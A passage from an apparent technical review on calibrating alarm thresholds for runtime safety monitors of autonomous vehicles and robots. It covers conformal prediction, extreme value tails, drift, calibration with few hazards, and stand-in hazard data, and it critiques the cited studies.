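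In the paper's worked example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average score of 0.038. The threshold is then 0.065 for a 1% false alarm rate, 0.076 for 0.1%, and 0.092 for one in 36,000. An engineer could calculate the last threshold from a few hundred images, but this is risky because the fit depends mostly on the many scores near the middle. A curve can match the histogram well and still be badly wrong about the most extreme one in 36,000 scores.

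SelfOracle also fits the curve to the images that trained the network. The network probably reproduces those better than new ones, which would make the threshold too low. A similar problem may explain the extra false alarms from Yang and colleagues' prompt filter. Calibration data should therefore be separate from training data with any method.

Extreme value theory avoids relying on the middle of the distribution by fitting only the highest scores. The engineer picks a high level u and looks at how far the scores above it exceed it. For most common distributions, these excesses approach one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, as u rises. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula, which assumes independent scores from a single distribution. Rearranging it gives the threshold for a target rate α:

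threshold = u + (σ/ξ) × [(α/s)^(−ξ) − 1],

where s is the share of normal scores above u, σ is the scale of the excesses and ξ is the shape of the tail. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with more extreme values, and a negative one means that the scores have an upper limit, as *Beyond the Norm* (2025) explains. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes u + σ × ln(s/α).

Suppose the engineer has only ten hours of driving, or 3,600 windows, and 5% of the scores exceed u = 10, with σ = 2. The true ξ is 0. An estimate based on those 180 scores can easily be off by 0.1, even if they are independent. With σ held fixed for simplicity, the effect on the threshold is as follows:

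| Estimated ξ | Threshold | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 20.5 | one in 11 hours |
| 0 | 25.0 | one in 100 hours |
| 0.1 | 32.3 | one in 3,900 hours |

The last row may look attractive, but a threshold that high would miss many more hazards.

The result also depends on u, which must be high enough for the Pareto curve to fit well but low enough to leave sufficient scores to fit. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) notes that a suitable number of top scores exists in theory but is not straightforward to choose in practice. There is also little evidence at very low rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses this method to set thresholds for a detector of changes in data streams. It notes that the fitted tail could in principle reach rates below one in N, where N is the number of normal scores, but tests only rates of 1% and 0.1%.

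A fitted tail cannot account for kinds of normal events that are missing from the calibration data. If the ten hours include no tunnels and tunnels produce scores around 40, every tunnel will set off the alarm. The threshold from a tail fit is therefore best treated as provisional and checked against the false alarms once the vehicle has driven a few hundred hours.

### Thresholds that change during a task

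A robot arm's normal scores may be low while it moves through empty space and higher while it grasps something. A constant threshold has to be high enough for the grasp, which makes it too high for the rest of the task. Several robot monitors therefore use successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the course of the task.

Taking a separate quantile at each moment, the obvious approach, raises too many false alarms. If each of 100 moments has a threshold that 5% of successful runs exceed, and the moments are independent, 99.4% of successful runs will raise at least one alarm. In practice the moments are correlated, so the figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

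A functional conformal band treats each run as a single case. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, build one in four steps:

1. They split the successful calibration runs into two groups, with about 30% in group A and 70% in group B.
2. From group A, they calculate the average score μ(t) at each moment t and a typical spread m(t).
3. For each run in group B, they find the largest value of (score − μ(t))/m(t) over the whole run.
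4. They take a quantile q of these largest values and set the threshold at μ(t) + q × m(t).

If q is the conformal order statistic and the runs are exchangeable, at most a fraction α of new successful runs will raise any alarm. Correlation within a run doesn't affect this bound, because each run contributes only one number.

Liu and colleagues trained their scores on both successful and failed runs but set the thresholds from successful runs alone. With OpenVLA, one of the robot-control networks they tested, the functional band had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 62% for separate quantiles at each moment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no alarm. The separate quantiles raised alarms much earlier, on average 15% of the way through a failed run instead of 45%, with missed failures counted as 100%. With a second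 network, π0, the band was also more accurate and slower. The band therefore had a lower false alarm rate but reacted later, and that delay may matter more on a vehicle than on a robot arm.

These bands measured time as a fraction of the whole run, but the length of a run isn't known in advance. Liu and colleagues use the average length of the successful calibration runs instead, so the threshold may be wrong for a robot that is slow but otherwise fine.

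Combining monitors weakens the limit on false alarms. Liu and colleagues use two monitors, one for the current camera view and one for the predicted result of the next movements, and raise an alarm if either does. If each raises false alarms in at most 15% of successful runs, the pair could do so in up to 30%. In one test at this setting, the combined alarm went off in 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs (28%) but 3 of 90 successful π0 runs (3%). The 15% setting was therefore a poor guide to either rate. Liu and colleagues use plain quantiles for q and claim no guarantee for a finite number of runs.

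Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, also use plain quantiles, in a monitor that tracks how a robot arm moves objects relative to one another. They call their guarantee asymptotic, meaning it holds only as the number of calibration runs grows without limit. They set the width of the band from only a few tens of demonstrations, and warn that the nominal rate is only a rough guide. With 25 runs and a target of 5%, for example, a plain quantile would give an expected false alarm rate of 7.7%, compared with 3.8% for the conformal threshold.

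When Rolland and colleagues set α to 5%, the monitor flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps, and when they set it to 99%, the monitor flagged only 10% to 15%. The mismatch is partly because α limits the share of runs with any alarm, not the share of time steps. Their main results average over settings of α from 80% to 95%, at which the band should flag most successful runs at some point. Those results are useful for comparing scores, but such thresholds would raise too many false alarms for an operator to accept.

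The guarantee also fails when the robot starts a different task, because the successful runs that set the band are not exchangeable with runs of the new task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used functional bands to compare several scores computed from the internal features of robot-control networks. On OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of a Mahalanobis score fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones, about the same as guessing. The paper's own score, which was also trained on failed runs, fell only from 85% to 83%. The change of task also affected the Mahalanobis score more in *SAFE*.

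A band that depends on elapsed time makes little sense for a car on public roads, which has no fixed sequence of phases. The method would better suit an aircraft on its landing approach or a shuttle on a fixed route.

### How much a stricter quantile can cost

A small test can show how quickly detection falls as the threshold rises. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. They trained one neural network on successful inspections to predict the next video frame, and trained a second network on known kinds of failure, such as a partly hidden gauge. They gave each video a single score, the highest in about ten seconds, so that correlation between frames would not affect the calibration.

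They set the first network's threshold from 45 successful videos, using the 90%, 95% or 100% quantile, and tested it on 53 OOD videos with glare, shadows or blur. The table gives the share of these videos above the threshold for five of their scores:

| Score | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | 100% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next frame's internal features | 94% | 87% | 0% |
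| Training loss | 91% | 75% | 0% |
| Euclidean distance from the average features | 75% | 64% | 0% |
| Error in reproducing pixels | 53% | 36% | 19% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% quantile is the highest calibration score, so its expected false alarm rate is 1 in 46, or about 2%. Lowering the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% cut detections from 50 to zero for the best-performing score other than the Mahalanobis distance. Presumably at least one successful calibration video scored higher than every OOD video, which put the threshold too high to detect any of them.

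Ho and colleagues warn that the Mahalanobis distance, which appears to solve the problem, overfits the calibration set because of the covariance problem described earlier. Some of the score's other results are hard to interpret. The two-network system using it reportedly classified exactly 90%, 95% and 100% of successful videos correctly at the three quantiles, but 90% of the 45 test videos would be 40.5 videos.

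Ho and colleagues preferred the 90% quantile, at which the system using feature-prediction error correctly classified about 91% of successes, known failures and OOD videos. But they needed the OOD test videos, not just normal data, to see that this quantile was best. A 10% false alarm rate may be tolerable for a robot that can look at the gauge again. At that rate, the example vehicle, whose windows also last ten seconds, would raise 36 false alarms an hour.

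### When the normal scores drift

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Cameras age, seasons change and developers update the network, any of which can alter the scores of safe windows. Very low false alarm rates are especially sensitive to these shifts. Suppose the example vehicle's safe scores follow the bell curve from before, and their standard deviation grows by 20%. A threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate would then give 14%, while a threshold set for one false alarm per 100 hours would give one every seven hours, 14 times the target.

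An operator would soon notice the extra false alarms if the monitor's scores rose. If the scores shrink instead, the false alarms stop, so nobody has a reason to complain even though the monitor misses more hazards. An unexpected fall in the alarm rate should therefore prompt an investigation too.

Recalibrating on recent unlabelled data can go badly wrong if the detector labels the data itself. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors that store the most unusual inputs in each batch as examples of OOD inputs. When a batch contains only normal inputs, such a detector still stores some of them, which makes similar normal inputs look more unusual. In tests where OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, more than 90% of the stored "OOD" examples were actually normal, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163. When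 the detector compared candidates only with a fixed reserve of normal data, no more than about 11% of the stored examples were mislabelled.

### Hazards in the calibration data

Undetected hazards in the calibration data raise the threshold. If the threshold is the highest of 36,000 scores, a single hazard can set it, and the monitor will then miss every hazard that scores lower. At one hazardous window per 10,000 hours, 100 hours of driving has only about a 1% chance of containing one, but a sensor glitch or a near miss could raise the threshold in the same way. More data reduces this effect. With ten times as many windows, the conformal threshold is the tenth-highest score, so one such window can raise it only to the ninth-highest normal score.

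Balachandran proposes a method called certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), which handles drift and contamination together without labels. It does not try to work out which recent inputs are normal. Instead, it changes the quantile:

1. CDC compares recent scores with the old calibration scores. If nothing has changed, half the recent scores should fall in the lower half of the old ones. If only 40% do, it estimates that 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 20% of recent inputs are OOD. It then adds a margin for sampling error.
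2. It multiplies the target false alarm rate by the estimated share of normal inputs. With a target of 10% and an upper estimate of 20% OOD, that gives 10% × 0.8 = 8%. It subtracts a second margin for sampling error.
3. It sets the threshold so that this share of recent scores lies above it, applies the threshold to the next batch, and repeats the process.

The monitor flags 8% of inputs, and at least 80% of inputs are normal, so the false alarm rate is at most 10% even if every flagged input is normal.

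The guarantee requires recent scores to be independent draws from one mixture of normal and OOD inputs, and the contamination estimate must not be too low. Upward drift makes the estimate too high, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee but reduces detections. The estimate can be too low if many OOD inputs have ordinary scores and there is little upward drift to compensate, which nobody can check without labels. The engineer can instead fix a maximum contamination rate in advance. This requires no assumption about what OOD inputs look like, but the true rate must stay below that maximum.

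Balachandran tested CDC with image, text and document networks, using a target false alarm rate of 10%. Thresholds based on old training data averaged 19.4% false alarms. In 1,695 tests with substantial drift and at most 10% contamination, CDC's false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. In the median test, CDC caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold based on correctly labelled current data. Its false alarm rate also stayed below the target when OOD inputs arrived in bursts, which breaks the independence assumption. The guarantee can be adapted to such bursts, but with 4,000 scores in bursts of 100 it needs a margin of about 40 percentage points, far more than the 10% target.

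The margins make CDC unsuitable for very low false alarm rates. With 4,000 recent scores and CDC's error allowance, η, set to 5%, the second margin is about two percentage points, which is small enough for a 10% target. For a 0.1% target, CDC needs more than 1.8 million windows, or about 5,100 hours of driving, to make the margin small enough. For one false alarm per 100 hours, it needs more than six million hours of recent driving. With less driving, CDC sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

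Balachandran also proves a limit on every method that recalibrates without labels. In one possible world, normal scores have drifted upwards. In another, they have not, but a share π of inputs are OOD and score exactly like the most unusual normal inputs. The two worlds can produce identical streams of scores, so no method can tell them apart without labels. A method that keeps the false alarm rate at or below α in the first world can catch at most this share of OOD inputs in the second:

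α / (π + α(1 − π)).

With a 10% target and 5% contamination, the limit is 69%. For the example vehicle's isolated hazards, at a target of one false alarm per 100 hours, it is 99%, high enough to hardly matter. But if dirt on a camera lens affects 1% of windows and gives them scores like those of the strangest normal windows, the limit is about 0.3%. A monitor that keeps adjusting to recent data would treat the dirty lens as normal, so someone would have to inspect the lens to discover the dirt.

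## Setting a threshold from a small number of hazardous cases

An engineer can use ten recorded hazards to set a threshold with an average miss rate of 9%, even though ten are too few to measure a miss rate, as the interval from 0.3% to 44.5% showed. The 9% is an average over every set of ten hazards the engineer might have recorded, and some of those sets produce a much worse threshold than others.

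### Ranking a new case among known hazards

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed the method for systems that warn a driver or a robot's operator. Their score measures safety, so low values mean danger. With the sign reversed, so that high values mean danger, the algorithm works like this:

1. Collect the scores of n known hazards.
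2. Score the new case and find its rank among them, counting from the top. If three known hazards score higher, its rank is 4. Break ties at random.
3. Divide the rank by n + 1. Raise an alarm if the result is at most 1 − e, where e is the chosen error allowance.

The monitor raises no alarm only when nearly all the known hazards score higher than the new case. If the new case is hazardous, the chance of a miss is at most e + 1/(n + 1).

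The proof uses the same ranking argument as the conformal limit on false alarms. If the new hazard is exchangeable with the n recorded ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The monitor misses it if its rank is above (1 − e)(n + 1). There are e(n + 1) such ranks, rounded up, which is less than e(n + 1) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 shows that the probability of a miss is less than e + 1/(n + 1). This bound holds however poor the score is.

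With 19 hazards and e = 5%, the monitor misses a new hazard only if it scores lower than all 19, which happens one time in 20. The true miss rate is therefore 5%, although the general bound gives 10% because it allows for rounding that doesn't occur here. Counting ranks directly is simpler and sharper. If scores never tie, a threshold just below the k-th lowest hazardous score has an average miss rate of

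k / (n + 1).

This is where the 18% in the earlier example came from, with the threshold just below the second-lowest of ten scores (2/11).

The formula doesn't include the base rate of hazards, so engineers can deliberately collect far more hazardous cases than ordinary driving would supply, as long as the search doesn't favour particular kinds. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from their data, which barely changed the results.

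### The price in false alarms

A monitor that always raises an alarm never misses a hazard, so a guarantee on misses alone is easy to satisfy. When the threshold is set to meet that guarantee, the quality of the score affects only the false alarms.

Luo and colleagues showed this with a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will pick up an object, treating a failed grasp as the hazard. At a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. At a target of 10%, it missed 10% of failures and raised false alarms on 4% of successful grasps. They then mixed random noise into the score. The miss rate stayed within its bound, but false alarms increased. When the score was pure noise, the monitor raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

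Luo and colleagues' driving test looks much better. Software predicted how the surrounding traffic would move, and a case counted as hazardous if another road user actually came too close. The score was the predicted distance, adjusted so that road users in the car's direction of travel counted as closer. They used two public datasets, nuScenes and one from Lyft, and drew one trajectory from each scene to keep the cases exchangeable. They calibrated on 50 to 70 hazardous cases in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data, and the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit. The false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

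This result probably won't carry over to a novelty score. The predicted distance estimates the same quantity that defined the hazard, while a novelty score is only loosely related to harm. The hazards also weren't rare. The nuScenes calibration split has 105 scenes, so roughly half or more of the sampled trajectories counted as hazardous, and most of these were presumably ordinary close traffic.

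Some targets are out of reach however good the score is. Luo and colleagues prove that if a rule uses only ranks and guarantees a miss rate of at most e from n hazards, its false alarm rate is at least

1 − (n + 1)e.

With ten hazards and a target miss rate of 2%, the lowest possible false alarm rate is 1 − 11 × 0.02 = 78%, or about 280 false alarms an hour for the example vehicle. A new hazard has a one in 11 chance of landing on any given rank, so a monitor that raises no alarm at even one rank misses at least 9% of hazards. To reduce that to 2%, the monitor has to raise an alarm 78% of the time regardless of the score. This limit matters only for target miss rates below 1/(n + 1).

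Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit applies to every rule, not just rules based on ranks. An engineer could try to avoid the limit by assuming a shape for the low end of the hazardous scores, as extreme value theory does for the high end of the normal ones, but the miss rate would then depend on that assumption, and ten scores are far too few to check it.

A reachable target can still produce too many false alarms. In the comparison of threshold rules, monitor A's hazardous scores lie 3 standard deviations above its safe ones. If its threshold were set just below the lowest of 19 hazardous scores, it would typically raise about 42 false alarms an hour, more than four times the rate at which the example vehicle is better off with no monitor.

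### Average and high-confidence guarantees

The 5% miss rate from 19 hazards is an average, so a particular threshold may miss well over 5% of hazards. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, explains the difference between guaranteeing an error rate on average and guaranteeing it with a stated confidence.

The stronger guarantee, 95% confidence that the threshold misses at most 5% of hazards, requires 59 independent recorded hazards. If the threshold is just below the lowest of n recorded hazards, its miss rate exceeds 5% only when all n scored above the level that 5% of all hazards fall below. Each does so with probability 0.95, so if the hazards are independent, all n do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. With n = 19, 38% of such thresholds would miss over 5% of hazards, and about 14% would miss over 10%. For 95% confidence, 0.95ⁿ has to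 be below 0.05. It is 0.051 for n = 58 and 0.0485 for n = 59.

| Target miss rate | Hazards needed on average | Hazards needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Luo and colleagues make the high-confidence guarantee appear to need far more hazards than this. They compare their method with a standard inequality that requires ln(1/δ)/(2e²) hazards, where δ is the accepted chance of failure, or about 600 for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence. But the inequality has to hold for miss rates of any size, and it is very loose for small ones. It implies that the high-confidence guarantee needs about thirty times as many hazards as the average one, while direct counting shows that it needs about three times as many.

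The calculation is much older than conformal prediction. In 1941 the statistician Wilks used ranked samples to set tolerance limits, which contain at least a given share of a population with a given confidence. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) explains that the usual form of conformal prediction, which uses a separate calibration set, amounts to applying Wilks's limits to the calibration scores.

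Tong and colleagues use the same calculation to correct the overshoot they found in ordinary threshold selection. Their "umbrella algorithm" works with any classifier that produces a score. To cap the miss rate at α, the engineer sets aside n hazards that played no part in training and places the threshold just below the k-th lowest of their scores. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds α is then

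sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j hazards from n. This is the probability that fewer than k of the recorded hazards come from the lowest-scoring share α. The algorithm picks the largest k that keeps this chance at or below δ.

For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, k stays at 1 until the engineer has 93 hazards. Until then, extra hazards mostly raise the confidence above the required 95%. With 80 hazards, the engineer still has to use the lowest score, and the confidence is 98%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) identifies this as a major limitation of Wilks's method, since the limits are often more extreme than necessary. In a monitor, a threshold that is lower than necessary causes more false alarms.

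Tong and colleagues use half of the priority cases to train the classifier and half to set the threshold. A supervised probe built this way would need 118 hazards to leave 59 for setting the threshold. A novelty score built from normal data needs no hazards for training, so all the recorded hazards can be used to set the threshold.

In one example, they trained classifiers to predict state-led mass killings from historical records. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded the start of a mass killing, and after training, 30 of those were left for setting the threshold. With the threshold set to give 90% confidence of missing at most 20% of mass killings, the best classifier would raise false alarms in up to about 40% of the other cases. This result assumes that the records are independent, which is doubtful if the same countries appear repeatedly.

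With ten hazards, the example vehicle's engineer has the following choices. The last column gives the median for monitor A over possible sets of ten hazards.

| Threshold just below the | Average miss rate | Limit on miss rate, 95% confidence | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest score | 9% | 26% | 24 |
| second-lowest | 18% | 39% | 8 |
| third-lowest | 27% | 51% | 3.4 |
| fourth-lowest | 36% | 61% | 1.5 |

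A guaranteed average miss rate of 36% is close to the best setting for this vehicle when a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, since the minimum-cost threshold found earlier missed 38%. Engineers who use these guarantees tend to pick a small target such as 5% by habit, but a much larger one may give a lower cost when hazards are rare.

### One driver or a whole fleet

Luo and colleagues argue that the average guarantee suits individual drivers, because most will never face more than one collision. A driver who knows nothing about how the calibration went can reasonably put the chance of a missed warning at 5%. They acknowledge that the guarantee may be much less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because misses can be correlated.

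A fleet operator has another reason to want more than the average guarantee. Every vehicle uses the same threshold, so an unlucky draw of the 19 hazards used to set it affects the whole fleet. If the fleet meets 1,000 hazards, the average guarantee allows a 14% chance that the expected number of misses is above 100. The operator and any regulator approving the threshold should therefore ask for the high-confidence guarantee, although it requires independent hazards, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

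Luo and colleagues play down the problem because the variance of the miss rate across their 100 splits of the Lyft data was always below 0.003. But at a target of 4%, the variance was 0.0019, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, more than the target itself. Some of that spread presumably comes from having few hazards in each test set, but the result hardly shows that a fleet operator can rely on a miss rate of 4%.

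Robot experiments also show the difference between the guarantees. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the internal features of robot-control networks. They chose its threshold to satisfy, with 90% confidence, both a cap on false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught before they happened. On familiar tasks, both requirements held in every run for which the method produced a threshold. A conformal method with only an average guarantee met its false alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs. An average guarantee allows the false alarm rate to exceed the target for many individual thresholds, though Podolinsky and colleagues count this result against the method.

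In 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, their method returned no threshold because it found none that met both requirements. This is useful because the engineer learns that the score is inadequate before anyone relies on it. A method with a guarantee on misses alone would have returned a threshold anyway, possibly one that almost always raises an alarm.

### Learning the score from the same few hazards

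The methods so far take the score as given. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use the same hazards both to build the score and to set its threshold. A person watches a robot's runs, often in simulation, and stops any that look unsafe. The monitor stores the state at which each unsafe run ended, along with many states from safe runs. With the sign reversed so that high values mean danger, the score is

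distance to the nearest safe state − distance to the nearest unsafe state,

using squared distances. Normally an engineer would have to keep some unsafe runs out of the score in order to calibrate on them. Feldman and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary here. They score each unsafe state against the others, leaving itself out, and show that a threshold based on those scores still keeps the average miss rate within the target.

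One test of the method used a simulated quadcopter that hit one of four obstacles in 52% of flights because its controller had no information about them. Calibrated on all 25 unsafe flights, the monitor could guarantee an average miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. A class-balanced random forest separated safe from unsafe flights about as well, but it could use only 10 of the 25 unsafe flights for calibration, so the lowest average miss rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%.

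The quadcopter experiment included a pure novelty score, the distance to the nearest safe state. Its miss rate stayed within the same bound, but it raised many false alarms because new flights often started far from any recorded safe state. Adding the locations of unsafe states made the score much more selective. A few hazardous examples can therefore improve the score as well as the threshold.

Feldman and colleagues also applied the method to camera images from a simulated quadcopter flying through a gate. They reduced each image to 400 numbers and fitted the method to 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights. The average miss rate stayed below the target with all four ways of reducing the images. Two simple statistical reductions gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pre-trained network.

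An alarm at the moment of failure satisfies this guarantee, though it may come too late to help. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calibrating on the state a quarter of a second before failure and counting any later warning as a miss. In simulations of aircraft with uncertain handling, using 50 runs in which sideways acceleration became too high, the average miss rate still stayed within the target. For a vehicle that needs two seconds to brake, the engineer should likewise take each hazard's score from at least two seconds before the harm.

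### When a conformal threshold catches less

A conformal threshold doesn't necessarily catch more hazards than one chosen another way. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared a conformal threshold with the one that maximises F1. Their monitor detects an event when the features of the current camera image are close enough to those of a reference image, such as one showing an obstacle.

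Calibration uses the largest distance in each run among the frames in which the event was actually happening, because the frame with that distance is the hardest to detect. Ranking these distances across runs gives a limit at which the monitor has at least a 90% probability of detecting every frame of the event in a new run.

For a simulated car reaching a goal, switching from the F1 threshold to the conformal one raised the share of event frames detected from 83% to 93% and lowered precision from 87% to 79%. But the share detected fell from 94% to 92% when the car was too close to an obstacle, the case most like a hazard, and from 99.9% to 88.3% when a robot arm grasped an object. The conformal threshold, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as the one that favours detection, is set only to target a chosen miss rate. If the F1 threshold already misses a smaller share of events, switching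 to the conformal one increases the misses.

The events in these tests were also fairly common. When hazards are as rare as the example vehicle's, maximising F1 makes monitor A raise almost no alarms. A conformal threshold would catch far more of these hazards, but it would raise many more false alarms.

### Hazards of a new kind

All these guarantees assume that future hazards come from the same source as the recorded ones. If the 19 recorded hazards are a random sample of the hazards the vehicle meets on certain roads, the next may well be of a new kind, and the 5% average already allows for that. However, the misses can all involve one kind of hazard. If 4% of hazards involve an unfamiliar type of trailer, the monitor can miss every one of them and still meet its target. To guarantee 5% on average for each kind separately, the engineer would need 19 hazards of each kind.

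The guarantee fails when the source changes, for example because the vehicle moves to a new city. It also fails if the recorded hazards were not a fair sample, and failure logs tend to over-represent faults that are easy to recognise. In the earlier example, fog hazards score 4 standard deviations above safe windows, and trailer hazards score only 2 above. If an engineer sets the threshold just below the lowest of 19 fog hazards, the average miss rate in fog is 5%, but the monitor would typically miss 58% of the trailers. With 59 fog hazards, the engineer could claim 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, but the monitor would typically still miss 39% of the trailers.

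Feldman and colleagues tested this with the quadcopter, using 25 unsafe flights and a target miss rate of 5%. They varied how often flights started in each half of the room, which affected which group of obstacles the quadcopter tended to hit. When the recorded failures included collisions with both groups, even in a 25:75 split, the miss rate stayed close to 5% whatever the mix in later flights. When the recorded failures left one group out, the miss rate rose steeply as collisions with that group became more common.

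They also give a limit on the damage. If d measures how far the distribution of hazards has moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap, the average miss rate is at most

e + n/(n + 1) × (2d − d²).

Suppose 10% of future hazards are of a kind that the recorded data left out, so that d is at most 0.1. With 25 recorded hazards and a 5% target, the limit on the miss rate is 23%. A simpler calculation gives a tighter limit of 14.5%, because at worst the monitor misses all of the new kind and 5% of the rest (10% + 0.9 × 5%). Neither limit is much use in advance, because nobody knows what share of future hazards will be new.

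High confidence doesn't help here either. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved their probe to new tasks, the requirement on early detection held in only 57% to 90% of the runs that had a threshold, and the cap on false alarms held in 40% to 86%.

Engineers can cause such a shift themselves by fixing the hazards they have recorded. Feldman and colleagues made the quadcopter's controller avoid states that the monitor flagged as unsafe. The collision rate fell from 52% to 32%, but the remaining collisions clustered near the corners of the obstacles, outside the region the monitor flagged. A different design, which kept the original controller until the monitor raised an alarm and then steered back towards a recorded safe flight, cut the rate to 14%. Because the quadcopter behaved as before until the alarm, the recorded hazards still represented the ones the monitor had to catch.

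Luo and colleagues suggest that engineers can collect new hazards when conditions change, since about 50 are enough. That is realistic for a gripper that often drops things, but the example vehicle would need half a million hours to collect that many. An easier check is to set the threshold using hazards from one city or season and count how many it catches from another. Feldman and colleagues propose the same comparison for two people who may disagree about what is unsafe. With ten hazards in each group, the comparison would reveal a large difference but could easily miss a moderate one.

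## Using simulated hazards, corrupted data and near misses as stand-ins

Because examples of real hazards take so long to collect, engineers will be tempted to tune the threshold on data that is easier to get, such as the network's ordinary mistakes, corrupted images, unrelated datasets, simulated crashes or near misses.

Suppose the monitor misses 10% of the stand-ins at the chosen threshold. It will miss at most 10% of real hazards only if they are no more likely than the stand-ins to score below that threshold. In the earlier example, fog hazards score on average 4 standard deviations above safe windows, and hazards involving unfamiliar trailers score 2 above. If the stand-ins score 3 above, with the same spread, the threshold is 1.72 standard deviations above the safe average. The monitor then misses 1% of the fog hazards but 39% of the trailer hazards, and it raises about 15 false alarms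 an hour. For fog alone, a threshold of 2.72 would have met the target with about one false alarm an hour. A threshold set on stand-ins therefore misses too many hazards when the stand-ins are easier to spot than real hazards, and raises unnecessary false alarms when they are harder to spot.

### What each stand-in must have in common with real hazards

Every network makes some mistakes on familiar data, so these mistakes are the easiest stand-ins to obtain. A threshold tuned on them carries over to real hazards if the monitor scores those hazards at least as high as the mistakes. This is plausible for hazards whose features differ greatly from the training data, but not for unfamiliar objects with ordinary features.

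To stand in for hazards, corrupted images, such as photographs with added fog or blur, must match the severity of real conditions and make the network fail. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) added several densities of synthetic fog to street scenes. Light fog was hard to detect, but it barely affected the networks that labelled the scenes. An engineer who counted every foggy image as a hazard would have to lower the threshold to catch images that the network handles well. It is better to count only the corrupted images on which the network fails.

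Images from an unrelated dataset can stand in for real hazards only if the hazards are at least as unfamiliar to the network. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that miss rates differ greatly between sets of unfamiliar images, so this is hard to ensure.

Simulated crashes can stand in for real ones only if the monitor gives similar scores to simulated and real images, and the crashes come about in the way real crashes do. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn that models of sensors, vehicles and their surroundings are not yet accurate enough to replace road tests, and that small inaccuracies can grow into large ones.

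The second condition can fail even when simulated traffic looks realistic. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated five junctions in Leeds with a model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. In five simulated hours, one junction had 27 crashes, equivalent to 47,304 a year, while the real junction had 2.67 a year. Three of the other four junctions had no simulated crashes. Crashes are so rare in the training data that the model had probably never learned how they happen.

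Near misses are real events, but the monitor may not score them the same as crashes. A car that cuts in sharply on a sunny day can look ordinary to the network. In the audit by Advani and colleagues, near-collisions were the hardest failures to predict.

### A controlled comparison of tuning data

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of tuning data matters. They built 24 monitors by combining three datasets of small images, two networks and four scores: Mahalanobis distance, boxes, softmax and energy. Each monitor had to reject every image that its network misclassified, whether or not the image was familiar.

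They tested each monitor against nine threats. Three were sets of unfamiliar images, three were corruptions (brightening, pixelation and blur), and three were attacks that alter an image to fool the network. For each threat they tuned the threshold on four different sets:

- familiar images only, including the ones the network got wrong
- familiar images plus examples of the actual threat
- familiar images plus the eight other threats
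- familiar images plus all nine threats

They then tested the threshold on new images of the familiar kind mixed with new examples of the actual threat. This gave 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 runs.

Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by maximising F1, and in 116 of the 864 runs the monitor rejected every test image. They blame the unbalanced mix of errors and correct predictions in the tuning sets. If 80% of the tuning images are errors, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.89, and a mediocre monitor may have no threshold that beats that. On the example vehicle, where hazards are rare, maximising F1 had the opposite effect. With stand-ins, the engineer decides how many hazards to include, so maximising F1 can give almost any threshold.

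Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to duplicate examples of the rarer class until the tuning set was roughly balanced and then maximise F1. The other was to use the geometric-mean rule, which does not depend on the proportion of each class.

Tuning on familiar images plus the actual threat worked best under both rules. Adding the eight other threats to that set made the results worse. With the other threats in the set, including the actual threat made no significant difference, presumably because so many other examples diluted it.

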